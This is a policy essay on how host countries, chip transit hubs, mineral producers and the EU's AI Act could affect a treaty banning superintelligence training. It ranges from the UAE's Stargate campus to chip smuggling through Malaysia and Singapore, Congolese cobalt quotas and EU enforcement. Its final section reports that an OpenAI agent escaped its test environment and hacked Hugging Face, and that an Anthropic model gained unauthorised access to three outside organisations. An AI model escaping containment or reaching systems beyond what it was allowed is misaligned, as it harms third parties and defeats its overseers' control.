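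Only a small part of the campus exists. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the developer had finished the first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts. The buildings may not have all their chips yet, so the capacity in use could be lower. But at the world's average efficiency in late 2025, 200 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 115,000 H100 chips. In about two and a half hours, those chips could perform the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft forbids.

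In return for access to chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of the Stargate venture, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. G42's first licence, which the Commerce Department granted in November 2025, was much smaller. It let the company buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. That is enough for roughly a third of the two finished buildings. American export licences are confidential, so outsiders know the conditions only in outline.

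Several parties could switch the campus off. The Emirati government could cut the power. Nobody could run the campus without the government's help, because at full size it would need electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). OpenAI could withdraw its models, and Oracle could stop managing the servers. Washington could order both companies to leave and refuse licences for more chips, but the installed chips would keep working for whoever held the building. If the UAE seized them, it would have a powerful cluster but no OpenAI engineers and no reliable source of replacement chips.

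Iran has shown that a country can also disrupt data centres by attacking them. After the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reported. Iran's armed forces also named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Emirati officials are now considering several smaller sites instead of one campus, with air defences and some buildings underground, though the first phase of the campus is going ahead.

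The war makes it harder for the UAE to defy Washington over AI, because it needs American protection. The UAE's money might give it more leverage than its land. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI could do without 200 megawatts of data centre capacity more easily than without $20 billion. But a fund that owns part of OpenAI would lose money if a ban succeeded.

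Saudi Arabia's plans are even further from completion. Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centres. It is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for them, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that sum would pay for about 80 megawatts before any borrowing. Like G42, Humain received an American licence for 35,000 chips in November 2025.

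### Hosting in return for access

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues that middle powers should host data centres to avoid being left behind. Under its plan, a country would build secure sites with a frontier company and get guaranteed access to the company's best models. Having sites abroad would also strengthen the company's position against its own government. Forethought mainly has democracies such as Britain and Japan in mind, but the Gulf states have gone furthest with the idea.

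The Emirati deal suggests that the guarantee would be weak. The UAE gave up Chinese partners and invested in American sites, but it still needs Washington's permission for each further batch of chips. Forethought recognises that a country cut off from American AI would have little to threaten with, and suggests that it be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Taiwan or the Netherlands could at least make that threat, but the UAE produces neither chips nor the equipment to make them.

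Forethought also says that middle powers could press the United States and China to pause reckless development. But a host country that had built its economy around guaranteed access to frontier models would have less reason to do so, since a pause would delay the models it had bargained for.

### Malaysia's missing import records

Malaysia became a major data-centre host much faster than the Gulf states. Data centres made up 0.4 percent of its approved investment in 2021 and nearly 44 percent, or RM95.8 billion, in the first half of 2026 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent them in Malaysia over the internet. Customs checks cannot prevent this because the chips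 never enter China.

Other chips may have physically left Malaysia. In July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, the country began requiring a permit to export or re-export American AI chips. But it requires no licence to import them, so officials have no list of imported chips to check exports against. Data centres also do not have to tell the government who their customers are. Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

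American officials suspected Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with a Malaysian arm called Speedmatrix, of sending Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned over his relationship with Megaspeed's former managing director, Alice Huang. On 10 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry said it had never cleared either company and was checking with customs whether their chips had left the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

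The United States then put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist, and Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with those companies. On 1 December Johari asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, complaining that "we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). His complaint is fair, because Nvidia and American officials have records that his officers lack, but Malaysia has not used its own power to make importers register.

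Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has promised to enforce export laws, partly to protect RM233 billion in semiconductor trade with the United States. He has also said that Malaysia will not accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing in the country. At present, each inspection of a shipment helps the United States against China, and both are among Malaysia's main trading partners. If China also supported a ban, Malaysia could check every shipment without taking sides.

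### Singapore's fraud cases

Companies buy far more chips through Singapore than they use there. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent, a minister told parliament in February 2025 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). Invoices would therefore mislead an inspector about where many of the chips are.

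Singapore began investigating suspicious server sales after an anonymous tip. Prosecutors allege that, between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that Aperia would use the servers it was buying. Servers from Dell and Super Micro went to Malaysia instead, according to preliminary findings (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The police have frozen about S$1 million in bank accounts and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, pleaded not guilty in July (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*).

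By 13 November 2026, Singapore had charged five people and six companies. The latest charges concern 917 servers that two other companies bought from Aperia. If each server held eight AI chips, the usual number, they would contain about 7,300 chips, enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit in a day and a half.

The main charge against the executives is fraud, for allegedly lying to their suppliers. Singapore is not prosecuting them for breaking American export rules. A ban would need its own offence, such as moving AI chips without registering them, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that someone deceived a seller. It would also need faster cooperation between governments. Singapore said in November that American officials had given it "limited information or assistance" in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies, and prosecutors were still filing charges three years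 after the first alleged false statement.

### How many chips smugglers move

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because nobody can count the shipments that succeed. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 covers a longer period and counts a chip more powerful than an H100 as more than one. The 917 servers in Singapore's latest charges would be about 1 percent of Epoch's total.

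According to a headline in The Information, Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang led to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the price in MIRI's draft, $7 billion would buy around 220,000 chips. The sum is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate but does not confirm it, because sales to a Chinese customer can include servers that stay in a third country.

Even 10,000 chips, the lowest estimate, would be more than enough to break the draft treaty's training limit. To catch them, inspectors would have to follow each chip from the factory to its final building. The factory would report the chip's serial number, the exporting country would record the shipment, customs officers in the importing country would confirm its arrival, and the data centre would register it. If a chip went missing, inspectors could use these records to find where its trail stopped.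 Without Malaysian arrival records, they couldn't tell whether a chip had disappeared before reaching Malaysia, inside the country or on the way out.

American officials can get sales records from Nvidia, but they cannot open a container in a Malaysian port without Malaysia's permission, so the customs services of transit countries are hard to replace. MIRI's registration threshold is 16 H100s, which fit into two servers. No customs service can search every container for something that small, so inspectors would also need to check regularly which registered chips were missing.

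### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has begun to make data centre hosts check their tenants. On 19 November 2026 it introduced a rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls these "Super Intelligence" chips, but it covers ordinary AI chips such as Nvidia's and is unrelated to a ban on superintelligence.

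The rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. Exporters anywhere also need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are exempt. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restored licence requirements for three groups of countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to one of these groups.

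"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an American measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days. The threshold suits a rule meant to slow Chinese frontier labs, but enforcing a ban like MIRI's would require finding clusters a small fraction of that size.

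Data centres that already supply that much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or lose access to chips. Teoh reported that Malaysian banks had paused about half of their financing deals for new data centres before the rule came out, while they waited for clarity from Washington.

Host governments and data centres are learning to do some of the work a ban would require, especially finding out who uses chips remotely. But their checks serve the United States in its rivalry with China, and American companies can still rent as much computing power as they like. A ban would have to apply the same checks to OpenAI's servers in Abu Dhabi.

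### What refusing to host would remove

Countries other than the United States and China host about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power. Their share of frontier training is probably smaller, because the largest training clusters are in the United States and companies use many foreign sites to serve nearby customers. The table below compares the capacity of several host countries with the 29.6 gigawatts that the world's AI data centres could draw in late 2025.

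| Host | Gigawatts | Share of the late-2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, buildings finished by December 2026 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| Malaysia, data centres of every kind | 1.4 | at most 5% |
| Stargate UAE, if finished | 1 | 3% |
| Whole UAE campus, if finished | 5 | 17% |
| Humain, if it builds everything it plans | more than 6 | more than 20% |
| All countries except the United States and China | about 5 | about 18% |

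These percentages overstate the hosts' current share of world capacity, which has grown a great deal since late 2025. Each existing site is now a smaller part of the total, and the Gulf plans will take years to carry out.

No host country could do much alone. If the UAE closed its two finished buildings, American labs would lose less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power. If every host outside the United States and China closed its sites and kept the chips, the loss would be about 18 percent. But with the world's total growing 3.3-fold a year, new chips would make up for that in about two months. The loss would be smaller if hosts let the owners take their chips home.

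The delay in finding electricity for new chips gives host countries their best chance of slowing a lab. Replacing all the foreign sites would take around 5 gigawatts of power. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the utility Dominion Energy said in 2024 that a large new connection could take up to seven years. Companies can sometimes avoid this wait. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days by using gas turbines and an existing factory. The first two buildings of the UAE project took about 19 months from announcement to completion.

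Refusing permission for new data centres would do more than closing existing ones. A lab that had counted on a gigawatt of capacity in the Gulf could lose a year or two on that part of its plans. But the whole region would have to refuse, because host countries compete with each other, unlike ASML, which is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Saudi Arabia would welcome a tenant that the UAE turned away, and India and Brazil also want data centres.

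### A haven for labs that want to avoid a ban

If the United States and China agreed on a ban but one country with well-equipped data centres stayed out, a lab could send that country researchers, money and a copy of its best model. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, accepts that one careless project anywhere could cancel out everyone else's caution, and that the fear of being overtaken might stop countries from joining.

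Its main answer is that the haven would run out of chips. It couldn't buy new ones from members of the agreement, and its existing chips would break down or become obsolete. Better algorithms could in theory make up for the shortage, but the team thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years.

The answer is convincing for a country that starts with a few hundred chips, but much less so for the UAE. The equivalent of 115,000 H100s could perform more than 10^27 operations in a year, over ten times the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers. Chip failures wouldn't solve the problem quickly either. If each year a tenth of the chips failed and algorithms became three times as efficient, the haven's useful computing power would still grow 2.7 times a year, or about twentyfold in three years. A small, isolated group of researchers would presumably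 make slower progress, but useful computing power would still grow at half that rate of improvement.

MIRI's team recognises that early membership matters, and calls it "vital" that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. The export licences that Washington grants now are therefore more important than they look, because each shipment to the Gulf before a ban adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find or remove.

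The agreement would also require members to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or take part in banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved to a haven would risk arrest. Some evidence suggests that such rules work. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American engineers soon left Chinese companies. It would be harder to stop Emirati researchers, who already have experience training large models. In 2023 a state institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a language model trained with nearly four times the 10^24 operations that MIRI would allow, though the institute rented the chips from Amazon.

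As a last resort, members could attack the haven's data centres. Iran has shown how easily missiles and drones can damage an ordinary one, but the UAE plans to spread its data centres out and bury some of them, which would make attacks harder. Doing so could also make the sites harder to spot from space and to inspect. The UAE has good reasons to protect itself from Iran, but a ban would have to give inspectors access to the underground sites from the start.

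The UAE has little reason to defy the United States and China together. It needs American weapons and chips and trade with both countries, and it signed the international call on AI in September 2026, as Singapore did. A government seems more likely to host a forbidden lab by failing to check its data centres than by openly sheltering the lab. Malaysia's trade minister saw no reason to investigate Speedmatrix until foreign pressure grew, and Malaysian law did not require data centres to name their customers. A lab hiding from a ban could rent space through a company like Speedmatrix without the host government deciding to shelter it.

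## Critical minerals from the Congo, Indonesia and other producers

AI chips and data centres contain metals from dozens of countries, many of which have no other part in the AI industry. *AI boom opens new front in US-China minerals race* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that new digital infrastructure is raising demand for gallium, germanium, indium and tantalum. If a producer could slow AI development by withholding a metal, even a poor country such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have some influence over a ban on superintelligence.

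### Who mines and who refines

Miners dig up ore, and refiners, often in another country, turn it into a pure metal or chemical that manufacturers can use. The mining shares below and most of the refining shares are based on the US Geological Survey's (USGS) *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). The rare earth refining share comes from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The nickel refining share is an estimate by the bank Macquarie, quoted in SunSirs' *Nickel Prices Surge as Indonesia Cuts Quota for World's Largest Mine* (2026).

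| Mineral | Use in AI hardware and data centres | Main mining countries | Main refining country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, power electronics | By-product, mostly of aluminium ore | China, 99% |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some high-speed chips | By-product of zinc ore and coal | China, about 60% |
| Tantalum | Small capacitors that steady a chip's power supply | Congo 52%, Rwanda 16%, Nigeria 16% | Several; China supplies 47% of US imports of metal and powder |
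| Cobalt | Some backup batteries, thin layers in chip wiring | Congo 73%, Indonesia 14% | China |
| Copper | Cables, transformers, cooling plates | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12% | China, 48% |
| Nickel | Stainless steel, plating, some backup batteries | Indonesia 67%, Philippines 7% | Indonesia, about 65% |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard drives, polishing powders | China 69%, United States 13% | China, 85% |

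China is the largest refiner of five of these seven minerals, but it mines little of the world's cobalt or copper. Chinese refineries are therefore the first to run short when the Congo stops exporting cobalt.

Governments don't always control their own mines either. The Congo produces about half of the world's tantalum, but M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, captured the country's most important tantalum mines, around Rubaya, in 2024. A government order to stop exporting tantalum would have had little effect there.

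### The Congo's cobalt suspensions

The London price of cobalt averaged less than $12 a pound in 2024, down from almost $29 two years earlier, because mines were producing far more than buyers wanted. In February 2025 the Congo stopped all cobalt exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of that year and up to 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027 (Ewing 2026, *Cobalt*). The country mined about 230,000 tonnes in 2025, so the annual quota is well under half of that output.

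The IEA estimates that cobalt prices rose by around 130 percent between January 2025 and April 2026, mostly because of the Congolese restrictions. The price of cobalt hydroxide, the half-processed material that makes up most of the Congo's exports, more than quadrupled and then fell by almost half, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). Exporters received around $58,000 a tonne at the start of 2026 and $33,500 in November, according to allAfrica's *La RDC suspend ses exportations de cobalt* (2026).

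The government then suspended exports again from 30 November 2026, and the regulator said it would review the decision after four months. The second suspension covers every kind of mine, from industrial sites to pits dug by hand. The regulator blamed weak consumption and growing stocks, according to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026).

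The policy seems to have made money for the Congo. The country exported 61,441 tonnes of cobalt in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. The 2026 exports would be worth about $2.1 billion at November's low price. The 2024 exports were also worth about $2.1 billion if cobalt hydroxide sold that year for a quarter of its price at the start of 2026. Prices were above November's low for most of 2026, so the Congo probably earned more that year while selling less than half as much.

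Mining companies bore part of the cost. The Chinese company CMOC, the Swiss company Glencore and Eurasian Resources Group hold the largest quotas, and all had to hold back cobalt they could otherwise have sold. In June 2026 the regulator also took away companies' unused export rights and gave them to a state-controlled entity, according to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). Refiners and battery makers paid more for the cobalt they could get. American companies had time to prepare, and their cobalt stocks rose from 956 to about 1,500 tonnes during 2025.

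The restrictions have also helped the Congo's competitors. Indonesia's cobalt output rose by about a quarter in 2025. Battery makers can avoid cobalt by using iron and phosphorus, as many in China already do. The Congo can raise the price of cobalt for a year or so, but a long embargo would shrink its market. There is no sign that the first embargo delayed any AI training.

### Indonesia's nickel ore ban

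Indonesia banned the export of unprocessed nickel ore in 2014 to attract factories, so companies that wanted the ore had to process it there. It relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in January 2020. By Macquarie's estimate, the country's share of the world's refined nickel grew from 6 percent in 2015 to about 65 percent in 2025. Chinese-led investment was the main reason, according to Mining Technology's *Capacity additions to lift Indonesia's nickel supply in 2026* (2026). The European Union won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to the organization's appeals body, which had no judges left, and the ban stayed in place.

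The new plants produced so much nickel that prices fell. The world has had a surplus since 2022, and Australia's output dropped by 54 percent in 2025 after low prices led several companies to shut mines, according to Stewart's *Nickel* (2026). As competitors closed, Indonesia gained more control over the price. In February 2026 it cut its annual limit on ore mining from 379 million to 260 million tonnes, and prices recovered, according to SunSirs' *Indonesia's 30% Cut in Nickel Ore Quotas Triggers Global Price Surge* (2026).

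The Congo is now copying Indonesia. A June 2026 government order bans the export of copper and cobalt concentrates, which are ores that have had only basic processing (Reuters, *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says*, 2026).

Indonesia's export ban succeeded because foreign companies could comply with it and still make a profit. An embargo in support of a ban on superintelligence would have to persuade AI companies to give up their main project, and they could not make up for that loss by building smelters. The embargo would also hurt the Chinese investors who built much of Indonesia's industry and the Indonesians who work in it.

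### China's controls and the American concessions

China has used minerals to change American policy. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned sales of both metals to the United States.

Despite the gallium ban, American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, to about 25 tonnes, though the average price rose by 30 percent, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*. Since China makes nearly all the world's new gallium, much of that metal was probably Chinese and reached the United States through other countries.

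China had more success with germanium. Its exports of the metal to all countries fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). American imports of the metal dropped by two-thirds in 2025. But American companies bought more germanium dioxide, which comes mainly from Belgium and Canada, so total germanium imports fell by only about a quarter.

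Rare earths had a much larger effect. In April 2025, after Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Some carmakers had to cut or pause production. According to *Rare Earths* (Johnston 2026), China added five more metals in October and announced controls on foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology. The controls on foreign products closely resembled the American rule that stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The Chinese government said it would decide case by case on rare earths for the most advanced chips. According to the IEA, full enforcement could put at risk $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China.

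The United States made concessions to China twice in 2025. In the summer it lifted recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China and let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to the deal on rare earth magnets. In November, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States halved a 20 percent tariff and suspended for a year the rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries such as Nexperia. China suspended its October controls and the gallium ban for the same period. It kept the April controls but gave some exporters general licences.

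A mineral embargo can change American policy on AI chips within months. China did this because it refines the metals, decides export licences customer by customer, and has an economy large enough to withstand American retaliation. The Congo has none of these advantages, and it sells most of its cobalt to Chinese refiners, who decide where the metal goes next.

The United States and its allies are looking for other suppliers, but this takes time. *US business group says some critical minerals are 'nearly unobtainable' from China* (2026) reports a survey in which 47 percent of companies had looked for alternatives and found none that would work. China's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to reach 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. The IEA estimates that alternative supply chains for magnets would need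 about $60 billion of investment over ten years, which is less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026.

### Copper in a one-gigawatt data centre

An AI data centre uses much more copper than any of the other six minerals, so copper gives producers their best chance of making developers feel a shortage. The copper industry often cites a Microsoft data centre near Chicago that used 2,177 tonnes, or about 27 tonnes per megawatt. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site, the planned size of Stargate UAE, would need about 27,000 tonnes.

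The world's refineries produced about 29 million tonnes of copper in 2025 (Flanagan, 2026, *Copper*), enough for a one-gigawatt site every eight hours. The 29.6 gigawatts of AI data centres that existed in late 2025 would contain about 800,000 tonnes, or ten days of production. American producers, consumers and metal exchanges held 450,000 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for 16 new one-gigawatt sites. Even if AI data centres need twice as much copper per gigawatt as the one in Chicago, they remain a small part of the market.

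The copper in a one-gigawatt site costs around $290 million at the average American price for 2025. If Chile, the Congo and Peru, which together mine almost half of the world's copper, all stopped exporting it and the price tripled, the developer would pay about $570 million more, or about 2 percent of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE.

Other customers could not absorb a tripling of the copper price so easily. Builders use 42 percent of the copper in the United States, and makers of vehicles and other transport equipment use 18 percent. Copper accounts for 10 to 15 percent of the price of transformers and power cables, so they would become 20 to 30 percent more expensive. An electric car contains roughly 80 kilograms of copper, and one large data centre uses as much as about 340,000 of these cars. House builders, car factories and electricity companies would cut back long before a frontier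 lab did. The embargo could still delay new data centres by making grid equipment scarce, but training would continue on the chips already installed.

A data centre uses even less cobalt. Five minutes of backup power for a one-gigawatt site requires about 83 megawatt-hours of batteries. If these had 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour, typical of an older type of car battery, the site would need 17 tonnes. Mines worldwide produced 310,000 tonnes in 2025. Many data centres use backup batteries with no cobalt.

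A mineral used in small quantities can still matter if it has only one source. American industry used about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, worth only $11 million at import prices, and consumers held about two months' supply. AI companies could outbid almost anyone for gallium, but that would not help if none reached the market, and only China could cause such a shortage.

Among countries without a frontier lab, the Congo and Rwanda come closest to controlling a critical mineral. Together they mine about two-thirds of the world's tantalum. According to *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026), electronics companies could replace some tantalum capacitors with ceramic, aluminium or niobium ones, though these may cost more or work less well. The two countries would also have to cooperate to restrict supply, even though Rwanda supports a rebellion in the Congo.

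### Pax Silica and the American agreement with the Congo

The United States launched Pax Silica, its pact on technology supply chains, in December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of it, described the pact at CSIS, a Washington research institute, as a coalition for economic security among the most technologically advanced economies. Qatar and the UAE were the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute. The Philippines joined in April 2026, with plans for a 16-square-kilometre industrial zone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature in June.

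The pact is a political declaration that places few legal obligations on its members. Governments affirm shared aims, such as reliable supply chains and less dependence on untrusted suppliers, but they do not promise to deliver any quantity of minerals, and the declaration sets no penalties. A member could therefore support a ban on superintelligence without breaking a specific commitment. But the *Pax Silica Declaration*, as published by the Government of Lithuania, presents growing demand from AI as a historic opportunity, and governments join largely to attract investment that depends on this growth.

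The American agreement with the Congo, signed on 4 December 2025, goes further. The Congo must keep a list of mines, mineral deposits and exploration areas called the Strategic Asset Reserve, and American investors have the right to make the first offer for anything on it, according to the IEA's *DRC-US Strategic Partnership Agreement*. The Congo named the first assets in February 2026. A committee with five members from each government oversees the list. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group critical of the deal, notes that American investors get preference even over Congolese ones.

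The United States also wants a share of what existing mines produce. Its development lender planned to invest in a company that trades Congolese minerals, and the investment could give American buyers the right of first refusal on copper and cobalt (Miridzhanian and Jones, 2025, *US Follows up on Congo-Rwanda Peace Deal with Plan to Secure Minerals*). The Congo's state mining company then announced a sale of 100,000 tonnes of copper to the United States (Mongabay, 2026, *DRC plans to export 100,000 metric tons of copper to the US*). The copper comes from a mine operated by CMOC and would be enough for nearly four of the one-gigawatt data centres mentioned above.

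The Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, suggests that President Félix Tshisekedi accepted these terms mainly because of the war in the east. The United States may be the only country able to make Rwanda withdraw. In return, the Congo gave up much of its freedom to work with other partners. The agreement did not prevent the cobalt suspension of November 2026, which also applies to American buyers. Tshisekedi could present that suspension as a way to raise prices, but an embargo meant to stop American AI companies would directly challenge the government whose help he needs against Rwanda.

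Indonesia has made promises to Washington too. In a July 2025 joint statement on trade, it agreed to remove restrictions on exporting industrial commodities, including critical minerals, to the United States.

### Could producers form an OPEC for AI?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the usual model for a producers' cartel. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. OPEC's members pumped about half the world's oil, and importers could not quickly replace it. Saudi Arabia and other rich members with small populations could afford to sell less for a while.

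Chile, Peru, Zambia and the Congo set up a similar organisation for copper in 1967, and Indonesia joined later. In the mid-1970s the members agreed to cut exports but failed to raise the price, partly because they needed the income and did not all cooperate. The organisation eventually dissolved. The same five countries now mine about 56 percent of the world's copper but refine only 19 percent.

A cobalt cartel would need only two members, since the Congo and Indonesia mine almost nine-tenths of the world's supply. But their interests conflict. Indonesia gets its cobalt as a by-product of nickel, so it cannot easily cut cobalt production without cutting nickel too, and it gains customers whenever the Congo stops exporting. Indonesia proposed a nickel cartel in 2022, but Canada, one of the producers it approached, was not interested.

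Producers could try to overcome these problems if they expected higher prices, but a cartel aimed at AI would be harder to hold together. Its members would have to give up sales to carmakers, builders and battery factories to influence a few companies that buy very little. Selling to everyone except AI developers would require the cartel to track each shipment through Chinese refineries and component factories. Even the Arab oil producers could not isolate their targets in 1973, because oil companies redirected other countries' oil to the United States and the Netherlands, much as traders kept supplying gallium to American buyers in 2025.

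## The European market and the rules for selling AI in it

Every country has customers, even if it has no mines or chip factories. A Japanese carmaker that wants to sell in Germany must meet European crash and emissions standards, although German officials can't give orders to a factory in Japan. A government can likewise decide what an American AI lab must do before anyone in the country may buy its models, even though it can't license the lab or send inspectors to Texas.

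The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the sale of AI. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But the Act mostly regulates sales, so it does little to control what developers build, as a ban on superintelligence would have to.

### The AI Act's rules for the largest models

The Act has basic rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

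The stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission says this threshold should capture the most advanced models. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs of even a tenth that size, so the EU sets conditions for selling models that the treaty would not allow anyone to train.

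Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also assess and reduce the risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Most leading Western labs have signed it, but Meta has not, reported Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

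The code comes closer to a ban than the Act does. Its signatories promise to stop developing a model if the risks become unacceptable. However, each developer decides for itself which risks are acceptable, and companies that don't sign have made no such promise.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the AI Act. It can also request that a developer restrict sales of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to the current wording on the Commission's *Article 93* page, and a developer that refuses risks a fine.

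The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with talks. But in September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases", Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

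| Part of the Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | In force |
| The same duties for models released earlier | Start on 2 August 2027 |
| Fines, and powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | Start on 2 December 2027 |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic have received such requests after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models,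 and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

### Models that nobody sells in Europe

The AI Office may have no power over these incidents, because both happened during testing. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called it an open question whether the Act covers models that escape.

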